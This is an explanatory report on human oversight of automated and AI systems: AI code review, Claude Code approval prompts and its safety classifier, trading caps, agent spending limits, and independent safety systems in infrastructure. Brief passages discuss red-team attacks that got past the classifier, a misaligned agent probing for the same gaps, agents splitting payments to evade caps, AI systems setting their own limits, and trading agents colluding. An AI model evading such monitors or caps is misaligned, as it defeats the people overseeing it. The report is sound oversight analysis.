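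He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed declined slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. Much of the earlier human review may not have been catching serious errors, or the AI reviewers may have caught enough of them. Harm may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss security flaws, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The study covers a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may not follow the same path. It is still good evidence that human review can shrink quickly without anyone deciding to abolish it.

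Companies that build AI face the same pressure. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found that code output was rising in leading open-source AI projects while human review comments per line were falling. They argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude model "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Under Anthropic's definition, a person still supervises this work and approves the output, but does not have to understand it.

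### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent that writes software may run hundreds of commands a day on its user's computer, some of which could delete files or leak data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

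Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are instructions typed directly to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review. At the benefits agency, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of decisions, because 99% are fine. Measuring how careful reviewers are requires knowing which cases are bad. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The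 refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic tested an automated classifier, a separate program that judges whether a command is safe, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The human testers had stopped only six of the 116 it let through. Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943, a very small gain given that it took the attention of more than a thousand people.

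Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas subtler ones would probably have been harder to spot. Data from real use supports the same conclusion, though less conclusively. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

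In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. If the classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session, the agent now goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This change probably makes most sessions safer, but it moves real authority further from the user. The company that built the agent also built the classifier that checks it, so the two could share a blind spot. When the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with attacks designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Ordinary use should involve far fewer such attempts, but a misaligned agent trying to avoid detection might look for the same gaps. Users can keep some control by writing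 rules about what the classifier must always block, making a few decisions in advance instead of hundreds as they arise.

### Making approval more effective

The most obvious improvement is to ask for approval less often and choose the cases better. Suppose the benefits agency sends its reviewers only the 200 riskiest decisions each day, which gives them 18 minutes for each. If they catch 80% of the bad decisions they review, they will stop more than they did before as long as the 200 include at least eight of the day's 20 bad ones. A random selection would include about two. The improvement depends on whether the agency can predict which decisions are likely to be wrong. Even if it cannot, it can select the decisions that would do the most damage if they were wrong, so that the errors it misses are mostly ones it can reverse.

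Consistent with this, Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. Some plan rejections will be matters of taste, such as preferring a different design. Still, people clearly engage more with plans, which they see less often and which show what the agent is trying to do.

Nobody has established how many AI agents one person can oversee. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the idea of span of control from management research, where it means the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They argue that institutions need to find out how many agents a person can oversee without getting too tired or making too many mistakes. That number will be lower for complex or critical work. They also want stricter checks on actions that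 cannot be undone, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email. They accept that close monitoring may sometimes make using an AI agent more expensive than giving the work to a person.

An institution can measure its own reviewers by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If the benefits agency slipped 100 bad decisions into the queue over a month and its reviewers caught 30, it would know their catch rate to within about nine percentage points either way. Airports do something similar when they add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. The agency could then set a rule based on the result, such as slowing the AI system down whenever the catch rate falls below 60%, so that the volume of decisions grows only as fast as the reviewers' ability to check them. The main weakness is that somebody has to think of the planted errors in advance, so reviewers may become good at catching those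 and remain poor at catching new kinds.

Deliberate friction makes it harder to approve without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several kinds with 199 participants, such as making people decide for themselves before seeing the AI system's suggestion, or making them wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explaining the suggestion did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Many users remove friction they dislike when they can. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. Friction is therefore more likely to last if it applies only to a few serious decisions and users cannot switch it off themselves.

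Tomašev and colleagues also want AI agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to take to a person. They describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. For an AI agent, this may include any instruction that does not break a safety rule, and in a long chain of agents, each can pass a slightly wrong instruction on to the next. Referring ambiguous requests to people would direct human attention to the cases that need it, but only if the agent judges ambiguity well and is not trying to hide anything.

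Reviewers also need to be able to refuse without being penalized. In aviation, large differences in rank have led to accidents because junior crew did not speak up, a problem that Tomašev and colleagues expect to recur with AI. The software company that He and colleagues studied measured its progress by completed pull requests, so a reviewer who held up a change was working against the company's main target. Reviewers who are protected from penalties for refusing should still be held responsible for careless approvals. In a 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But reviewers who are held accountable without the time or power to refuse are there mainly to take the blame, a situation Green warned about.

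Someone who understands nothing of what she is approving cannot use her approval power well. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for AI developers, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. Those people may use AI tools to find and display their work but not to produce answers. For each important aspect, at least one of them must be able to explain what they built and why, but nobody has to explain things about AI models that the whole field does not understand. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. Failing should not count against anyone's performance review, because a penalty would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

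Audits like these don't need to cover every project. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, checking 17 at random gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for the most advanced AI that makes such proof of understanding a condition for continuing development. The benefits agency could try a simpler version right away by picking 17 approved cases at random and asking the reviewers to explain them.

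Green proposes moving the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before a government agency used an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, it would have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could not use an algorithm that violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, even with human oversight. The public would then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. This puts the burden on the people who decide to buy the system and have months to think about it, which is fairer than putting it on a reviewer who has 1.8 minutes.

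Institutional oversight can fail too, because a public body can approve a long report as carelessly as a reviewer approves a case, especially if it wants the savings. Evidence gathered at the start can also soon be out of date, as it would have been at the software company, where human review shrank within months. Green's process would work better if the agency also had to keep measuring the share of errors its reviewers catch after the system goes live. The process covers only government, so private companies would need a regulator or an outside auditor to take the public's role.

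### When approval works

Approval gives people real control over decisions that are rare and can wait. For example, a request to raise an AI system's spending cap might come up a few times a year, several people can examine it independently, and if they refuse, the system carries on under the old cap. Approval gives people much less control when refusing is dangerous, as when a power grid is close to collapse, or when they have only seconds to decide, as can happen when approving military targets.

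It also helps if the reviewer has information that did not come from the system, as the people who exposed the false missile alarm of 1980 did. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary and reasons has little to compare them with, however much time she has. She also needs the skill to judge the case, which is harder to keep once the system does most of the work.

For the 1,800 routine decisions that the benefits agency no longer sends to its reviewers, a right of appeal may protect people better than approval did. Someone whose benefits stop by mistake usually knows more about the case than a reviewer could learn in two minutes, and has a strong reason to complain. Appeals to an official who examines the case from the beginning therefore direct human attention to decisions that are more likely to be wrong. But few people will report errors in their favour, and some will be too ill or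 too frightened of the agency to appeal, so the agency would still need to check a random sample of decisions for the errors that appeals miss.

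## How do caps on automated trading and payments work?

A trading program can send thousands of orders in the time a person needs to read one, so nobody can approve each order in advance. Regulators rely on authority caps that software enforces. A cap can apply to a single order, to everything a firm has at risk, or to a whole market. Regulators wrote these caps for conventional trading programs, but most also cover an AI agent whose orders go through the same systems. The main US rule took effect in 2011, so there is a long record of how such caps work and fail.

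### From a single order to the whole market

In the United States, investors' orders reach a stock exchange through a broker. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, makes the broker responsible for checking them. The broker's controls must reject any order whose price or size is outside set limits, and any that appears to duplicate another (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). For example, if a customer types 100,000 shares instead of 1,000, the controls should block the order before it reaches the exchange.

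The broker must also set a total credit limit for each customer and a total capital limit for itself, and its controls must reject orders that would exceed either one. The limits must be "appropriate", but the rule sets no dollar amounts. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these limits, so a customer such as a hedge fund cannot raise its own. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

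The European Union's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, which requires similar checks from firms that trade by algorithm. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after it has run a set number of times, until a designated employee switches it back on. Firms must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders on every exchange. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, considers this essential because an algorithm may not behave as expected. However, cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so a firm can stop a faulty program and still own billions of dollars of shares it did not mean to buy.

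Exchanges add limits that apply to everyone. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to cap the number of orders each member sends per second and to have mechanisms for managing volatility. US exchanges enforce a price band around each share, which for most large companies extends 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. Trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

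| Bound | Who sets it and can change it | Does it act without a human decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size checks on each order | The broker or trading firm | Yes |
| Credit and capital limits | The broker, for itself and its customers | Yes |
| EU throttle on repeated trades | The trading firm | Yes, but only a person can switch the strategy back on |
| EU kill function | EU law requires it, and the firm decides how to use it | Usually not |
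| US price bands and market-wide halts | The exchanges, with the SEC's approval | Yes |

A cap on the size of each order does little by itself, because it doesn't limit the number of orders. A program capped at $1 million per order can still trade $1 billion a minute if it sends 1,000 orders a minute. Suppose the firm also caps its exposure, the value of the positions it holds, at $50 million. If every order is a $1 million purchase, the program must stop after 50 orders, or three seconds. The firm can then lose at most $50 million on those purchases, however fast the program trades and whatever goes wrong with it.

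### What happened at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in listed US shares, had no working cap on its total exposure. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. In the preceding days, Knight installed new code on its order router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, which was due to start on the morning of 1 August. The router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to install the code on one of them.

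That server still held Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a flag that had once switched it on. Power Peg originally stopped sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter that made it stop, and nobody had tested the function since.

When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of almost $150 million a minute. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million getting out of them.

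Several controls could have limited the damage. Knight checked orders before they reached the router but did not compare what came out of the router with what went in. It limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but did not apply this limit to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. Knight's positions grew by more than $2 million a second on average. The account where unmatched trades collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders.

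Knight also had staff monitoring its trading. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and did not show the limits, which they had to know already. Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, and its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

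Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for a year, and Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied it, largely by listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. After a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by using test data in live trading, Knight fixed only that problem. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, but had to pay an independent consultant to review its controls, including whether its firm-wide capital limits would automatically block orders.

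The rule had required that link all along, so the rule's existence was no evidence that the cap worked. Testing gives better evidence. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, treats periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. RTS 6 requires a yearly test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. Such a test might have exposed the slow monitoring screen.

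### Why capping each firm does not cap the market

Knight's error hurt Knight most, but in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 the whole US market fell within minutes and then largely recovered. The S&P 500 was down 4.4% for the day at 2:40 p.m. and as much as 8.6% by 2:47. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, investigated the crash and published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

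At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a member of the futures regulator, put their value at over $4 billion. The selling program had a limit of sorts. It targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, according to the passage of the report that Mother Jones (2010) quotes.

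Other traders could raise that limit by trading more. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes how high-frequency firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades counted as volume, so the program could sell faster while genuine buyers were disappearing. A cap on exposure would hardly have restrained the high-frequency firms, because their holdings barely changed.

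CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, said that its credit controls, order limits and price bands had all worked as designed, and that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume. CME had an interest in defending its market, but if it was right, prices collapsed even though the exchange's limits on individual firms held. Some firms' own limits made the collapse worse. Many automated traders stopped trading when prices moved too far, which was prudent for each of them but took buyers out of a falling market.

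Suppose 100 firms each have the $50 million exposure cap described earlier and run similar models that all start selling at the same moment. Together the firms can sell $5 billion in three seconds without any firm exceeding its cap. That is more than the fund manager sold over about 20 minutes in 2010. Halving every cap would still allow $2.5 billion of sales and would make ordinary trading more expensive. No single firm can see the total, so correlated errors like this need a market-wide limit.

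A limit on a single market helped end the Flash Crash. According to preliminary findings from the SEC (2010), prices began to rebound when CME's automatic "Stop Logic" paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The halt covering all US shares did not trigger because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, which had fallen only about 9.2%. Exchanges later introduced price bands and replaced the 10% threshold with a 7% fall in the S&P 500, a threshold that would have halted trading that day.

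A trading halt works if traders use it to reconsider. People who see a sound company's shares trading at one cent can work out that something is wrong and start buying. A hundred copies of one AI model might all resume selling, so for AI traders the rules for restarting may matter as much as the halt itself.

### Spending limits for AI agents

AI agents have begun to buy things for consumers, and several companies have designed ways to limit what they spend. In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that uses payment mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a person has allowed an agent to buy. A buyer who is present signs the exact basket and price, while one who will be away signs instructions beforehand, such as two concert tickets for up to $200 in total before Friday, and the agent may buy when it finds a match. Another record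 shows the bank or card network that an agent is involved. The companies handling the payment can then check it against the mandate and reject anything the mandate doesn't allow.

The user sets this limit and can raise it by signing another mandate. Ten mandates of $200 allow $2,000 of spending, unless the user's bank or digital wallet also caps the total. A price limit also does not ensure that the purchase is any good, so an agent can buy worthless tickets for $199 and stay within a $200 limit.

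Agents that trade for ordinary investors have similar limits. Boston 25 News' *What happens to your money* compares five platforms that introduced agent trading in 2026. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, confines the agent to a separate account, where the user limits its capital, permitted assets and the size of each trade. The stockbroker Robinhood also requires a separate account but does not supervise the agent. On all five platforms, the customer bears the loss from a bad investment decision. Rule 15c3-5 still applies to the broker that gives an agent's orders access to a stock exchange, but it is meant to protect brokers and markets, so a customer could lose her savings without coming near the broker's limit.

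Keeping an agent's money in a separate account may be too weak a cap. In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, an AI trading bot that an OpenAI employee had built and given $50,000, tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency. It instead sent everything it had, about $250,000 according to the bot, within three days of going live. Its wallet limited the loss to the balance, but the balance had apparently grown fivefold. A $100 limit on each transfer would have prevented almost all of the loss, but it would also have blocked legitimate large trades.

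### Which rules bind AI agents?

In 2025 and 2026, financial regulators mostly applied existing rules to AI agents and added advice. In the United States, FINRA's *GenAI*, part of an annual report that Goodwin (2026) dates to 9 December 2025, warns that agents may exceed the authority their users meant to give them. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop and how to restrict what agents can do. This advice isn't binding, but firms must still follow FINRA's rules on supervising their business, whatever technology they use.

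FINRA has held to this position as agents have spread. Ruppert's post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, listed agents that devise strategies and execute trades among the types that brokers were starting to explore, but ended with a disclaimer that it created no new requirements. InvestmentNews covered the post in January in *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). In October another FINRA executive said that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", as quoted in IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*.

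In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, also relies on existing law. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reports that the FCA would apply two binding sets of rules: its senior managers regime, which holds named executives responsible for wrongdoing, and its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to put customers' interests first. In guidance from November 2026, the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent at all, but left the decision to them, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

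The Bank of England, which oversees the stability of the British financial system, is more worried about many agents acting together. *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports a deputy governor's view that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new regulation. By July the Bank was exploring "kill switches" for trading, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). A switch that stopped many firms at once would need careful design because it could remove buyers as well as sellers, as happened on a smaller scale in 2010.

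In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, wrote that understanding, testing and "credible points of intervention" had to come before regulation (The Straits Times, *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that trading agents might also collude (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee itself examined what could happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026), but none of these statements limits what an agent may do.

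The Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators but cannot bind them. Its October 2025 report on AI was about how authorities could monitor adoption, including the financial industry's dependence on a few suppliers.

This caution may be reasonable while agents mostly assist people. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. But those firms may not be typical of the industry, and the survey provides little evidence of how quickly they will let agents act alone.

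### How caps erode

A firm can raise a threshold, and often should, because a growing business needs to trade more. But five increases of 20%, each of which may look modest, raise a $50 million cap to about $124 million. Rule 15c3-5 lets the broker judge what is appropriate, so nothing outside the firm stops these increases unless an examiner objects. Public authorities also loosen caps. According to The Straits Times, the Bank of England stood by a proposal to relax an absolute cap on banks' leverage (roughly, how much they may borrow relative to their capital) while warning that risks in the financial system were rising. The Bank said other tools could manage the risk better, and it kept the option of tightening a related requirement.

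Splitting transactions can also get around a cap. A program with a $1 million limit on each order can trade $18 million by sending 20 orders of $900,000. Splitting is often innocent, since routers like Knight's exist to break up large orders. The remedy is to count the total over a period, as Rule 15c3-5 does with its capital thresholds. US law goes further with cash and makes it a crime to split bank deposits to avoid the reports that banks must file on amounts over $10,000. An AI agent might split payments without anyone intending to evade a rule. If its user asks for a $900 flight and the limit is $500 per payment, it may find that two payments of $450 work.

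Exemptions can weaken a cap without changing its limit. The SEC may exempt any broker from Rule 15c3-5 if it considers this in the public interest, and Knight's own price check in effect exempted orders that arrived before the market opened. RTS 6 allows a narrower exception. A firm may submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk management staff must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it.

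Some existing approval rules also make it harder for AI agents to make payments. The UK requires strong customer authentication, which usually means that a buyer has to prove her identity in two ways. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, this requirement was designed for payments that people start. It fits poorly with agents that make many payments on someone's behalf. UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, asked for more flexibility in some payment rules, along with updated safeguards, in its *Response to call for views* (2025). Payment Expert's *FCA eyes rule change as agentic AI comes to payments* (2026) reports that the FCA said in March 2026 it would consider changing the rules. Replacing a check on each payment with a signed mandate might be sensible, but only if the new rules also limit what an agent can spend in total.

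AI systems could also start setting the thresholds. Rule 15c3-5 requires the broker to control them but does not require a person to choose them. A broker could let an AI system adjust its limits every minute as market conditions change, and still have its chief executive certify the arrangement once a year. If that system also did the trading, it would be setting its own limits.

### Why financial markets have kept their caps

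Despite these pressures, brokers and exchanges still have caps more than a decade after Knight's failure, and US exchanges have tightened some of theirs. One reason is that an automatic check costs little and rarely blocks a profitable trade, so a firm gains almost nothing by removing it. Requiring a person to approve every order would have made modern trading impossible, and firms would have fought that rule much harder.

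The firm that controls a cap also tends to bear the loss when the cap fails. Knight bore its own loss, and its parent company merged with a rival within a year. A broker that lets a customer trade too much may have to cover that customer's debts. Clearing firms, which stand behind other firms' trades, have the same reason to be strict, and RTS 6 requires them to set position limits for their clients. A common regulator also helps, because its rules apply to a firm's competitors too.

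Trading failures are also easy to see. Knight Capital's lasted 45 minutes and caused a loss that could be measured exactly, so it was hard to argue that the firm's controls had been adequate. The number of disasters the caps have prevented cannot be known from the record, and the caps are still untested in any market against large numbers of capable AI agents acting alike.

Consumer payments have fewer of these advantages. Customers of the five trading platforms set many of their own limits and bear their own losses, so the platforms have less reason to insist on tight limits. Many individual losses will also be too small to attract attention. If a faulty model overspent by $40 for each of 5 million users, the total would be $200 million, but no single user would have lost enough to sue. If the agent's provider had to repay such losses, it would have the same reason as brokers to keep caps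 tight.

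## How is automated control limited in power grids and other infrastructure?

Some control of infrastructure has to be automatic because people are too slow. When a tree touches a high-voltage power line, the current surges and the voltage drops. A protective relay measures both and can disconnect the line in less than 0.1 seconds, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on a huge power cut in 2003. If the relay needed an engineer's approval, the fault would damage equipment while the engineer was still reading the alarm.

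The alternative to approval is an operating envelope, a set of physical limits such as a maximum temperature or a minimum voltage. The main controller can take any action within these limits. A separate, simpler safety system enforces them, and the main controller cannot alter that system. The main controller can therefore be very complicated, even an AI model that nobody fully understands, because people don't have to understand it to know that the safety system will shut the plant down in time.

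### How a separate safety system works

Suppose a chemical plant uses an AI system to run a vessel in which the ingredients give off heat as they react. The hotter the mixture gets, the faster it reacts, and above about 200°C it could burst the vessel. The AI system adjusts the feed and the cooling every few seconds and normally keeps the temperature between 150°C and 165°C. The plant also has a safety instrumented system, with its own sensors, computer and valve, which works in four steps:

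1. Sensor. Three thermometers that the AI system does not use measure the temperature.
2. Logic. A small dedicated computer checks whether at least two of the three read above 180°C.
3. Trip. If they do, the computer cuts the power that holds open a valve on the feed pipe, and a spring closes it. A power failure has the same effect, so the valve fails in the safe direction.
4. Manual reset. The valve stays shut even after the vessel cools. An engineer has to find out what went wrong and then reset the system by hand.

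The two-out-of-three rule allows for faulty thermometers. If each has a 1% chance of missing a dangerous temperature, and they fail independently, at least two will miss it only about three times in 10,000. The rule also prevents a single thermometer that wrongly reads high from shutting down the plant.

The safety system also has to be independent of the AI system. Suppose the AI system drives the vessel past 180°C once a year, and the safety system fails to respond one time in 1,000. The vessel will then overheat unchecked about once in 1,000 years. But if the AI system could change the safety computer's settings, a single error could both overheat the vessel and raise the limit to 250°C, and this estimate would no longer hold. Without the manual reset, the AI system could restart the feed and repeat its mistake every few minutes, and the staff might never look into the cause.

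The most common relays on power lines divide voltage by current, and an unusually low result normally means a short circuit. Each relay has three settings. The first disconnects the line immediately for faults on the nearest 80% of it. The second acts after a short delay and covers the whole line and a little beyond. The third acts after a longer delay and covers faults well past the end of the line, as a backup in case other relays fail.

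### How operators lost control in 2003

People still have to keep the system within its safe operating limits, and they need accurate information to do so. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had the authority to prevent a blackout that left tens of millions of people in the United States and Canada without power. They did not use it because the software that should have warned them had failed, and they had not noticed.

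The control room's alarm program stopped working at about 2:14 p.m. The Register (2004) reported that a coding error had let two processes write to the same data at once, which sent the program into an endless loop. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. At 2:41 the main server failed, and its programs, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 and thought they had fixed the problem. They did not check with the control room, where the alarms were still frozen.

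Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines touched trees and disconnected, and each loss pushed more power onto the lines that remained. The operators also received reports by phone. A neighbouring utility called at 2:32 and again at 3:19 about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem. A nuclear plant called repeatedly about voltage spikes. It was 3:42 before an operator told the computer staff that something was seriously wrong with the system.

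Industry policy gave the operators the right and the duty to cut off customers if necessary to save the grid. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57 p.m. could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for doing this, and nobody tried to do it by hand. At 4:05:57 another major line disconnected, and the failures then spread too fast for anyone to stop. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

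FirstEnergy's alarm program was ordinary software, and the company had good reason to rely on it because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once. But the operators' formal authority over the grid was of little use once they no longer knew what was happening on it. They also trusted a screen showing no alarms over several telephone calls, which looks like automation bias. The lack of simulator training for emergencies also contributed. An AI system that filtered alarms could leave operators in a similar position even without crashing.

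### Which rules are binding?

US grid rules now address this failure. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its standard *TOP-010-1(i)* requires companies that operate transmission lines or balance supply and demand to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. *IRO-018-1(i)* applies the same requirement to reliability coordinators, which oversee wider regions. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) explains that the monitor should keep working when the alarm software stalls. This is the same principle of independence as in the chemical plant.

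A monitor like this might well have alerted FirstEnergy's operators. It would be less useful with an AI system that ranked alarms by importance and placed the critical one fortieth, because the alarm software would still be running and the monitor would have no failure to report.

Nuclear rules reserve more for people. The US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) requires reactor operators to be licensed. It defines a reactor's controls as equipment that directly affects its power level or reactivity, which is roughly how fast the chain reaction is growing or shrinking. At plants licensed under Part 53, a newer set of rules in the same code, the company may let only licensed operators manipulate the controls, apart from specified exceptions, which makes this a reserved decision. Staff may use other equipment that could affect the reactor's power only while an operator is monitoring the plant,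 which puts a human on the loop.

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires an operator to be present at the controls. Its design criteria call for a control room from which staff can run the plant normally and keep it safe in an accident.

These rules strictly limit who may operate the controls but are less strict about who makes the decisions. An operator who always followed a program's recommendations without checking them would still be the one manipulating the controls.

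### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

The most direct official advice on AI in infrastructure is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies from the United States and allied countries. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and traffic signals.

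CISA and its partners want companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an AI system is changing the instructions that run a plant, companies should plan for a person to step in when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or a separate sensor shows something unexpected. They say large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, partly because they can invent plausible but false information.

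Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Companies should decide in advance how poorly the AI system must perform before they switch back, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace it. CISA also warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage.

Some of the advice would limit an AI system's authority through network design. CISA prefers that plants send data out to the AI system without giving it a permanent connection back in. The system can then recommend a change to a pump's speed but cannot make the change itself. Contracts with suppliers should also let the plant's operator switch AI features off. Otherwise a company could acquire an AI controller in a routine equipment upgrade and have no way to remove it.

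CISA's guidance suggests that as companies gain experience, their software safety thresholds can move from fixed settings to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns. This might catch faults that a fixed limit would miss, but it could also weaken the separation between the controller and the safety system. A fixed limit of 180°C is easy to test, whereas an anomaly detection model may have blind spots, possibly the same ones as the AI controller it is checking. A plant could avoid this by adding anomaly detection while keeping the fixed limit.

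All of this is voluntary, and CISA states that the document imposes no requirements. Binding AI rules would be hard to write now because most international technical standards for AI concern office and business computing. The EU's AI Act will impose oversight duties on some AI used in infrastructure, but not before December 2027.

### How much authority does AI have now?

In published descriptions of grid control rooms, AI mostly gives advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes systems that give staff real-time insights and recommendations. In the trade publication Utility Dive, a manager at the chipmaker Nvidia expected people to remain in the loop for now. The article also reported concerns that AI could bypass human decisions and cause the failures it was meant to prevent.

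AI already has some direct control over individual machines. CISA reports that some modern industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. Language models and AI agents typically work further from the machines, in business planning, often with data exported from the plant.

No AI system in these accounts has the final say over a whole grid or plant. But ERCOT's paper dates from August 2025, and AI has improved considerably since then, so the paper is weak evidence of what control rooms were doing in late 2026. An AI system that only gives advice can also have a lot of authority in practice. ERCOT wants its systems to help operators decide faster at critical moments, when operators have the least time to check a recommendation.

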